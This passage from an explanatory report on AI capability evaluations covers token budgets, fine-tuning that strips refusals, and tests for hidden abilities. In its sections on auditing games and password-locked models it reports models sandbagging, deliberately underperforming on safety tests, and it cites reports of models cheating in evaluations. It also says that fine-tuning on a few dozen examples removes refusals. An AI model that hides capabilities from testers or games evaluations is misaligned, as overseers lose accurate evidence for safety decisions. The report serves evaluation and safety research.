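Epoch AI estimates that the original run cost roughly $20,000, which would put the cost of the three additional problems at about $67,000 each. The 14 successful attempts across all five solved problems cost less than $4,600 in total. The rest of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that Astra never solved, because nobody knew in advance which problems it could solve.

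Both the cap and the number of attempts mattered. Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so repeating the original test might not have produced them. Two of the three problems were solved in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt with a larger budget could easily have failed on them.

The further attempts weren't systematic, but a pricing error allowed a cleaner comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their software calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, so the failed attempts in the original run had actually cost $545–572. During that run, Astra disproved a third problem for $405. They left this result out of the official score. Astra's score on that run would therefore be two problems with a $300 limit and three with a limit of about $550.

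Even this comparison isn't exact, because Astra had access to its remaining budget and its pace was based on the wrong figure. The same caution applies whenever testers use longer runs to estimate the score at a smaller budget.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by people and by models other than Astra, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. A 3% score under a fixed budget can therefore quickly come to understate what is achievable, although the count doesn't measure how much more Astra itself could have solved.

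### Choosing the cap

Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is usually high under a very low token cap, because few runs succeed, and rises again when a high cap prolongs runs that would fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the cap between these extremes where cost per success is lowest.

That is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it can set the cap too low for a safety test. In a hypothetical example, 100 runs under a low cap cost $200 and produce 20 successes, or $10 per success. Under a higher cap, the same 100 runs cost $1,000 and produce 28 successes, or about $36 per success. The low cap is more efficient, but an attacker who needs one of the eight extra successes would pay the additional $100 that each one costs.

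Evaluators should instead base the cap on their claim about the actor. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average cyber run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Someone with $3,000 could afford around 300 average runs, so evaluators can't justify a lower cap by saying the attacker lacks money. The cost falls mainly on evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

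Testers can set the token cap by starting with the hardest development tasks and repeatedly doubling the cap. They can stop when the last doubling raises the success rate by less than an amount they chose in advance and few failed runs are running out of tokens, or when the cap reaches what the actor could spend on one task. With 500 runs, a threshold of 1 percentage point would allow up to four extra successes from the last doubling, which makes it less sensitive to chance than the study's threshold. The number of attempts should match what the actor could make, with enough runs to estimate the success rate over that many attempts. AISI has also released optstop, an open-source tool for deciding when to stop adding compute to an evaluation.

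When the testers' money runs out while the curve is still rising, they should report the score as a lower bound, together with the full curve, its slope at the cap and the share of failed runs that ended there. Readers also need the number of attempts and the rules on resubmission and feedback. These details are often missing. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 69% omitted the token budget and 56% omitted the number of runs per task.

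Suppose a model scores 30% with 25 million tokens and 34% with 50 million, and the developer's alarm threshold is 40%. If the score kept rising by 4 points per doubling, it would reach about 47% at 500 million tokens, which the specified actor can afford. The trend might not hold, and AISI still lists predicting high-budget results from cheaper runs as an open question. The developer can pay for longer runs or act as if the model had reached the threshold, but it can't claim on this evidence that the model passed.

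## Fine-tuning the model before testing it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike giving it more tokens or more attempts, so a test meant to cover actors who can fine-tune has to include some training. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, teach the format and habits a task needs, or add knowledge and skill. The resources required range from a few dozen examples to millions of dollars, so testers need to know which of these effects they want.

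### What the training changes and what it costs

Refusals take the least effort to remove. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 51 examples. The models then complied with most of the dangerous biology requests they had tended to refuse, and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology stayed the same or improved. The team multiplies accuracy by compliance to get what it calls effective dangerous capability. Suppose a model knows 70% of the answers, and training raises its compliance from 5% to 90% without teaching it any biology. Its effective dangerous capability rises from 3.5% to 63%.

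Teaching a model better working habits costs somewhat more. An agent may know enough to do a task and still fail because it writes tool calls in the wrong form or never checks its work. Under METR's guidelines, training in following instructions and using tools is basic preparation for any model. The model can be trained on its own successful attempts, and a small training run of this kind costs tens of dollars in computing.

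Adding knowledge or skill is the most expensive, because experts have to write or check the data and the run is longer. How well it works also depends on what the model saw in its original training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that filtering text about biological hazards out of the original training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning than safeguards added afterwards did. It also cites tests in which the best methods for making a model forget a subject withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. A tester who stops after a hundred steps could therefore wrongly conclude that the protection is lasting.

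A single fine-tuning run often has all three effects. Testers can roughly separate them by training in stages and scoring the model after each one: first removing refusals, then training on harmless tasks in the same format, and finally training on the subject itself. The table shows which stages a test needs.

| The actor has | Refusals | Format and habits | Knowledge and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
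| A chat window or ordinary API | Remove them, because jailbreaks may do the same for the actor | Use good prompts and scaffolds; light training is a cautious substitute | Leave out |
| A fine-tuning API | Remove them | Train | Train on data that might pass the provider's screening, within the actor's budget |
| Stolen weights | Remove them | Train | Train up to the thief's budget and expertise |
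| Published weights | Remove them | Train | Train as well as the most capable group likely to share its version could |

Training the model in the subject doesn't belong in the first row because it would produce a model the actor can't have. The actor can still search the web or paste documents into the prompt, so the test should allow for that through tools.

### Self-training against cheaper methods

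Wei and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, compared fine-tuning with cheaper ways to improve a cyber agent. They assumed an attacker with no expert data or stronger model to learn from, only feedback on whether a solution is right. The budget was 8 hours on one H100 (a data-centre GPU), or the equivalent on several, which cost less than $36.

The agent was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks. The tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. Ten were unsolvable because of dead servers, missing files or images that the model couldn't read. The team divided the other 90 into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty.

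The team tried five changes. The agent could make more attempts at each task, take more steps per attempt, or rewrite its own instructions after each failure. It could also redesign the scaffold's workflow, guided by its score on the development tasks. The fifth change was self-training, which meant fine-tuning the model on its own 33 successful runs from the development set.

The table gives average counts from the study's analysis of failures, with success rates calculated from them.

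| Change to the agent | Test tasks unsolved, of 36 | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (20 steps, one attempt) | 16.2 | 55% | – |
| 30 steps | 15.1 | 58% | Gains ended at 40 steps, which cost 2.5 GPU-hours |
| Self-training, 5 passes over the data | 16.8 | 53% | 7.1 GPU-hours |
| Workflow redesigned twice | 13.2 | 63% | About 5.5 GPU-hours |
| Ten plain attempts | 7.0 | 81% | 8 GPU-hours cover up to 33 attempts |
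| Ten attempts with rewritten instructions | 6.7 | 81% | 8 GPU-hours cover up to 15 attempts |

The cheaper methods performed best. Wei and colleagues concluded that rewriting the instructions was the best use of the full budget, and reported a relative improvement of more than 40% over the baseline. Their baseline was a 58% success rate on one attempt, so a 40% improvement means solving about 81% of the tasks. The 58% differs from the 55% in the table because it comes from a slightly different set of runs.

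Ten attempts with the original instructions nearly reach that figure, so most of the improvement came from trying again. Repeated attempts work only against targets that can be reset. By the tenth attempt, the advantage of rewriting the instructions had shrunk to 0.3 tasks, and each rewritten attempt used about twice as much of the budget as an unchanged one.

An attacker with only one chance gains much less. Redesigning the workflow helped most in the failure counts. It raised the success rate by about 8 points and used less compute than self-training.

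The evidence on self-training is inconsistent. Wei and colleagues write that training for five passes over the 33 runs made the model better on the test set at every number of attempts. But they also report 16.8 unsolved tasks after training, compared with 16.2 before. The 0.6-task difference could easily be noise, and any true gain with a single attempt was probably small. Collecting the successes took 1.7 GPU-hours, training took 4.3 and testing took 1.1, which used most of the budget and left enough for at most three further attempts per task.

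Training for ten passes improved the model's results on single attempts at the development tasks, but it also made the model's answers less varied. Extra attempts therefore helped it less, which matters when reporting pass@k. On the test tasks, the average number of runs that ended with the agent repeating one command rose from 0.9 to 1.8. Testers should score both the original and the fine-tuned model at the number of attempts the actor can make, and use the better result.

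These results don't show that fine-tuning is generally a poor investment. The team fine-tuned one model from 2024 on 33 examples and didn't use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Attackers can also reuse a fine-tuned model on thousands of targets, whereas they have to pay for extra attempts on each one.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

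Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify.

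The team assumed an attacker with technical experts, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can't train a model of this quality from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own training system, mostly for reinforcement learning, so the simulated attacker had better tools than most real ones would.

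The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general scientific ability. For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in an environment with a terminal and a browser.

#### Biology

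Removing refusals had a large effect on some tests. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' score of about 20%. That rise doesn't measure how much biology the model learned from the training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to anti-refusal training and the browser.

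Improving the model's skill was harder. The researchers created training data for finding errors in laboratory protocols, the ability furthest below expert level in early tests, but the model still fell short of the experts. Having many copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help on the two tests where the researchers tried it.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below the High level in its safety rules. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

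#### Cybersecurity

Training barely improved the cyber results. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that require a chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

Most failures came from general weaknesses in agentic work, such as misjudging time limits, sending malformed tool calls and giving up too early. Gpt-oss had already received extensive training in such work. Refusals could not explain the low scores, because the original model had never refused these tasks. The browser added little, since the trained agent didn't try to use it in 74% of cases. Other methods added no more than four points each. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate at the professional level.

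These results are for a model from August 2025. A stronger model that sometimes succeeds at the hard tasks would give reinforcement learning more successes to reward, so testers can't assume that cyber training would be as ineffective now.

#### The release decision and its weak points

OpenAI says the findings contributed to its decision to release the weights. It argued that even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored lower on average than a closed model it considered safe enough, and that other open models already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss on most biology tests.

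The second part is stronger than it may look. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and therefore overstated the fine-tuned gpt-oss's advantage.

But comparing each new model with existing ones can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. If ten releases each add two points, the total rises by 20 points, though no single release stands out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say developers must also consider absolute risk.

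The absolute part depends on OpenAI's own judgement of o3. The company already treated the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so being below o3 doesn't establish a wide margin. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the gpt-oss results as evidence that open models had nearly caught up with closed ones. It puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on tacit biology knowledge, while Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned version one point above o3. The two figures may refer to different versions, but both gaps are small. The best models on that test were within five points of the estimate for human experts.

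The training may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues note that their data sets were small and incomplete, that their scaffolds were simple, and that restoring text filtered from the original training might add knowledge that reinforcement learning can't. They had one piece of evidence that more biology text wouldn't bring a quick gain. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on about twice as much of some biology data as gpt-oss, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests after the same anti-refusal training.

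### Open-weight releases in 2026

Guidance published in 2026 has moved towards OpenAI's approach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. It recommends that developers consider the whole range of versions that others might make, including by means other than fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that without advance testing, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone misuses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also says that a worst-case assessment requires fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

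Developers can support a release with less demanding evidence. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Its model card, on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, reports benchmark tests for chemical and biological risk and rates that risk moderate or lower. Meta inferred the same rating for cyber and loss-of-control risks because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which already had that rating.

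On three biology tests of the kind SecureBio ran for OpenAI, Muse Glimmer scored 41.5%, 52.3% and 37.0%. Gemma4-31B, an open model of similar size, scored higher on all three. This supports the claim that the unmodified Muse Glimmer adds little to what people can already download. The inference about cyber risk is less secure, because a weaker model trained for one domain may overtake a stronger general model in that domain. The stronger model's rating is therefore sufficient evidence about the weaker one only if it allowed for such training or left a wide margin.

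In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), the model is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training for use without the controls on Meta's own services. This training may protect ordinary users from harmful answers, but it is weak evidence that the model would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, since a few dozen examples were enough to undo the refusals of Llama 3.

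### When fine-tuning doesn't raise the score

If training doesn't raise a model's score, the model may be near its limit, or the training may have been inadequate. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate demonstrations, so the model may get worse if they are worse than its own best work. Demonstrations from a stronger model can also fail, because they may depend on abilities the learner lacks. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful cyber runs from a precursor of o3 and saw no improvement, even after gpt-oss had rephrased the runs in its own words.

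The fine-tuning data may also leave out important tasks. OpenAI's 264 cyber challenges covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Fifty examples can be enough to remove refusals but far too few to teach a skill, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their own small data sets may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.

Reinforcement learning needs a first success. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts and the training run makes 64 attempts, the chance of seeing even one success is

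1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6%.

With only a right-or-wrong score, the other 94% of such runs give the model nothing to learn from on that task. Self-training has the same weakness. Qwen solved 33 of its 54 development tasks in one pass, but it failed an average of 193.5 of 200 harder tasks from a university competition, which would leave only six or seven successes to train on. Testers can start with easier versions of the tasks, give hints or award partial credit, then remove the help before the final test.

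Fine-tuning without tools also doesn't show how much tools would add. The browser accounted for much of gpt-oss's gain in biology, and a test without it would have missed that gain. OpenAI's scaffolds were simple, and Wallace and colleagues cite several studies in which better organised agents achieved more. The scaffold and the training can also depend on each other, since a model may use a new tool badly until it is trained on that tool.

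The training record helps distinguish these cases. If the score on the training tasks never rises, the run probably failed to teach anything, and testers should check the data, the settings and the number of successes before drawing conclusions about the model. If the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't, the model has probably learned little beyond those training tasks. OpenAI guarded against this by using one set of challenges for training, another to decide when to stop and a third for the final score. It also blocked websites that contained solutions.

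Even a good record does not show whether the method could have uncovered an ability the model was hiding. Finding that out requires the separate check described in the next section.

### Testing without the weights

Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a model because they don't have its weights. They lose little by this if their claim covers only people with an ordinary account and the developer supplies a helpful-only model. OpenAI used its helpful-only o3 to estimate the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The Princeton results suggest that evaluators who can't fine-tune should spend a small budget on prompts, workflow and repeated attempts.

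If the provider sells fine-tuning, evaluators should use that service and ask for an exemption from its data screening. Without the exemption, a low score may mean only that the screening blocked the evaluators' training data.

A claim about stolen or published weights needs more evidence. The evaluators can specify a training run and ask the developer to carry it out, keeping the final tasks secret until the run is over. They have to trust the developer to train the model competently, but they can check the training record for the signs of failure described above.

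Fine-tuning a similar open model and adding its gain to the closed model's score is a poor substitute for fine-tuning the closed model itself. One team's training of gpt-oss brought large gains on some biology tests and almost none in cybersecurity, so a gain measured on a different model could be badly wrong. Evaluators who can't arrange any training should state that their result doesn't cover an actor who can fine-tune.

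## Checking that the elicitation was good enough

A model may still score low after testers have fixed the bugs, tried other scaffolds, raised the budget and trained it. The testers can't tell from the score alone whether the model is unable to do the task, the model held back, or they did their work badly.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, showed that testers can mistake a weak model for a sandbagging one, and vice versa. They gave a team five models and asked which ones were sandbagging. One model, Cedar, had 70 billion parameters but deliberately performed at about the level of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Another, Yew, was Llama-3.1-8B itself, padded with layers that do nothing to make it look larger. After 160 person-hours, the testers gave Cedar a 25% chance of sandbagging and Yew a 95% chance. The testers probably exaggerated their confidence,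 because the rules rewarded confident answers. Still, they had expected Yew to be more capable than it was, and they read its ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as deliberate.

A model can sandbag because of how its developer trained it, even if it has no plans of its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to fail safety tests. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, either by hiding a dangerous ability while trying to remove it, or by training the model not to refuse openly and making it underperform quietly instead. If the model then underperforms only during tests, the tests will miss an ability that an attacker can use in full.

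AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, as of December 2025, models could sandbag when told to, but AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. This is only mildly reassuring, because Taylor's testers were poor at spotting sandbagging.

### Models with a known hidden ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability the testers have missed. A password-locked model, which researchers have trained to hide a capability unless a password appears in the prompt, provides a known answer. Let L be its score without the password, P its score with the password, and E the score that testers reach without knowing the password. The share of the hidden performance they recover is

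R = (E − L) / (P − L).

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the testers have recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) ran this check on models of about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

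Low-quality demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made the locked models better than Llama 7B but often left them far below their own scores with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Even correct demonstrations left a large gap on the task of explaining faults in code, probably because the models couldn't imitate them well.

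Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on both code tasks without any good demonstrations. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct solution for the training to reward. Ryd and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning alone mostly failed on a model trained to sandbag. Training under weak supervision, where the supervisor is less capable than the model, recovered most of the performance, which is hopeful for testers whose model is better at the task than they are.

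Elicitation methods that need fewer resources are less dependable. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues tested prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering (adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs) on two kinds of model locked to hide an ability. Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant kind of model. A low score after prompting alone is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent.

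### When the testers don't know which model is hiding something

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were hiding an ability. The testers in the blind exercise did not know whether any given model was hiding one, and three of their five models were not. Some of those three had distracting habits, such as switching languages mid-answer.

In the first round, the testers could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release.

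Prompting misled the testers most. They tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. Signals of deception inside Cedar indicated the correct answer, but the testers had seen false alarms from the same method and didn't trust it enough to act on it.

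In the second round, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each task, they trained the model on one transcript of a stronger model succeeding. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the testers correctly changed their verdict on it to sandbagging. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they lost confidence in their correct suspicion of Oak, the other sandbagging model, because they ran out of time to train it on the hacking tasks where it held back. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five.

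After the exercise, Taylor and colleagues gave Oak that missing training, and its score on the hacking tasks rose by about 35 points. The password had raised the score by only 13 points, so R was about 270%. The training had evidently improved Oak beyond the ability it was hiding. Honest models also improved, in one case by 10 points on hard science questions. Some of these gains are probably inflated, because the testers kept the version of each model from whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation itself. After training, most models scored nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated game.

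A large gain after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. Testers who only need a score for a safety decision don't have to establish whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on the kind of task in the evaluation, which removes the underperformance whatever its cause. If the actor can fine-tune, the higher score is the relevant one even if the model wasn't sandbagging. Otherwise, the higher score may overstate what the actor could do, but it still shows how inaccurate the original score would be if the model had been sandbagging.

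The training has to cover the right tasks. Training Cedar on one task usually improved it on others, because it held back almost everywhere. The same approach barely improved Oak's hacking score. Training against refusals helped neither model and worsened performance on most tasks. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden performance through training, but often with data much closer to the test. The results for Oak support Redwood Research's warning that a helpful-only model may still sandbag selectively.

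Testers can write a demonstration for a hacking puzzle, but for open-ended research they may have no example answer to give the model, and perhaps no reliable way to judge its attempts.

### Do planted abilities resemble natural ones?

One objection to all these experiments is that researchers hid the abilities themselves and may have left them unusually easy to find. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that a method's success on an easily unlocked model mainly shows that the model's abilities were poorly hidden.

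Greenblatt and colleagues concede that a password is a simple rule, while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to give strong answers when the password was present, which may have made those answers easier to elicit. They think their results are less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about intentional sandbagging. The method also covers only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so it can't show what a better tool would add.

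Intentional sandbagging might also be harder to undo. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons about its situation could adapt to the testers' efforts. But it could also be easier to catch if that reasoning appears in its written working. Their exercise can't settle this, because both sandbagging models came from the same original model and only one team of testers took part.

An experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues bears directly on the objection. They trained very small models on a toy task and compared models locked from the start with models locked afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still only a small number. It would be rash to assume the same ratio for a model thousands of times larger.

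The check is useful even if planted abilities are easy to find. A procedure that can't recover an ability known to be there is unlikely to recover one that is harder to reach, so a failure is informative. Passing the check removes only one reason to distrust the procedure. METR's guidelines suggest, as an optional step, applying the check to the whole evaluation by running the evaluation on a password-locked model and confirming that the lock doesn't change the final score.

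### A second team

Another way to check is to ask other people to beat the score. This can expose bad prompts, missing tools and habits that the first team no longer notices. Project Zero did this kind of check on Meta's tests without being asked.

The research group Palisade has both improved on another team's result and tested its own agent against those of outside teams. The paper introducing InterCode CTF reported success rates of up to 40%, and a Palisade team later reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*). In March 2025 Palisade entered its agent from that project, React&Plan, in a competition it had organised with the training company Hack The Box. Outside teams could enter their own agents and compete for $7,500 in prizes. The challenges were meant to be ones React&Plan would solve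 about half the time. A week later, some of the same teams entered a larger and more varied competition.

| Agent | First event, solved of 20 | Second event, solved of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | – |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade's Aider | – | 3 |

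Anyone who had relied on React&Plan in the first event would have underestimated what AI agents could do. Petrov and Volkov see this as a reason to offer bounties, which certainly cost little. But Palisade's other entry, ordinary Claude Code with a prompt about hacking competitions, also solved 19, so Palisade could have found most of the gap by running a second agent itself. The event compared whole agents, so some of the difference may come from their underlying models.

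The time spent on an entry was a poor guide to its result. The CAI team had spent about 500 hours on its agent and Imperturbable's developer had spent 17, but both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the first event. With only one challenge left unsolved, the event couldn't have shown much difference between them.

The second event shows how much a result can depend on details of the set-up. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with external machines, and Palisade hadn't designed its agents for that. CAI's result was also too low. *CAI* (2025), the team's own paper, reports that the team stopped its agents after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. It finished 859th out of 8,129 teams.

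If nobody claims a bounty, the model may be near its limit, or no skilled team may have tried. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents to the first event. None of them entered, though one uninvited company did. In the second event, CAI was the only outside AI team. Organisers should therefore report who took part and how long they worked. Open competitions are unsuitable for subjects like biological weapons, because nobody should publish realistic tasks about them. A developer can instead hire a second team under the same secrecy rules as the first.

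The second team should have the same model and budget and a fresh set of held-out tasks. Otherwise it may score higher only because it spent more or fitted its agent to tasks it had already seen. Someone also has to read its successful runs to check for cheating, because a team paid to raise a score has little reason to look for it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

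If a strong second team also fails to raise the score, poor work by the first team becomes a less likely explanation for the low result. The model may still be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, with both teams. Both teams may also have read the same papers and missed the same idea.

### A model that others have already tested

Testers can also run their procedure on a well-known model and compare the result with what others have achieved. METR recommends this and gives GPT-4 as an example. If the model does much worse than expected, something is probably wrong with the tools, the budget or the scoring. METR planned to name an expected score after a full trial, but its 2024 guidelines don't contain one.

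A good result on the familiar model is weaker evidence about the new one. AISI describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", and testers have had more time to learn what suits an older model. A scaffold that discards private reasoning might pass this check with a model that doesn't rely on that reasoning, but lead testers to badly underestimate a model that does, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The best reference is a recent, well-studied model from the same developer, tested with the same kinds of tools.

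### The testers' declaration

In its guidelines, METR asks testers to declare at the end of their work that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. By this, METR means that the testers don't think another team is likely to improve significantly on their test-set score.

In a note to the guidelines, METR sets a weaker requirement. Testers only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably bring a large gain within a week. They don't have to rule out that another team trying 100 strategies might find one that does. If a second team got lucky on its 80th idea, the testers' expectation would prove wrong, but they could still have been right about the methods known when they signed.

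METR proposes two ways to test the declaration afterwards. Another team can try to beat the score, or evaluators can compare the projected performance with what agents later achieve. To make the first test fair, the testers should say in advance what result would prove them wrong. They might declare that a second team with the same model, two weeks and $5,000 won't raise the held-out score from 30% to more than 45%. If the second team succeeds with a method that was already public when the testers signed, the testers should not have signed. By that standard, nobody should have signed a declaration for the buffer overflow tests in *CyberSecEval 2*, because the main ideas behind Naptime had already been published.

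A declaration about what people know is weak because a team that hasn't looked very hard can sign it in good faith. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a stricter rule. Regulation should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and to justify them to outside experts. If the justification is inadequate, development should stop. As in their other paper on evaluations, they think developers may be able to justify adequate elicitation when the risk is people misusing a model, but they see no clear way at present to justify it when the risk is a model acting on its own.

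*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that third parties can hardly verify full elicitation, so it requires developers to list the methods they used and the limits on resources. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without this information, a claim about a model's capability applies only to one testing configuration. Outside reviewers should also ask for the results of the checks, including how much of a planted ability the procedure recovered and what the second team tried before it gave up.

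## Estimating what later techniques will add

Even a strong second team can use only the techniques that exist at the time. The third part of the gap, F − A, comes from techniques that appear afterwards, so testers have to estimate it from what later techniques added to earlier models. The evidence for this step is thinner than for the others, and much of it concerns models from 2023 or earlier.

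### Compute-equivalent gain

If a better prompt adds 10 points to a mathematics score and a search tool adds 10 points to a trivia score, the two gains may still differ greatly in size, because points are harder to win on some benchmarks than on others. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. They calculate this compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

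1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would have. The calculation assumes that all the models were trained as efficiently as possible for the compute used.

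The third step is the hardest. Davidson and colleagues could often find only a lower bound, by looking for a small enhanced model that beat a large plain one. For example, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. This combination beat a version of GPT-3 trained with 26 times as much compute, so adding the verifier helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

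Where they wanted an exact figure, they assumed that the score rises by a fixed number of points, s, each time compute grows tenfold. An enhancement that adds g points is then worth

C′/C = 10^(g/s).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score rises 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. An enhancement that adds 12 points then matches the gain from using 10^1.5, or about 32, times the compute. If the score rises only 4 points per tenfold increase, the same 12 points match the gain from using 10^3, or 1,000, times the compute. The second multiplier is larger because extra compute raises the score more slowly, not because the enhancement is better.

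Some of the paper's estimates are implausible for this reason. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the straight-line method gives an estimate that the fine-tuning was worth 5 times the compute. On the harder MATH benchmark, the estimate was 1,700 times, and it rose to 1.2 million times when the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a straight line probably doesn't describe how these scores grow. The smallest Minerva beat a PaLM model 67 times its size on MATH, and this direct comparison gives a more credible lower bound of 67 for the fine-tuning.

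### What the 2023 survey found

The survey covered published results for about 14 techniques. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The table gives a selection.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training, share of original compute | Cost per use, multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | 1 |
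| Chain of thought (reasoning in writing before answering) | About 9 on some mathematics tests, less on others | 0 | 10 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
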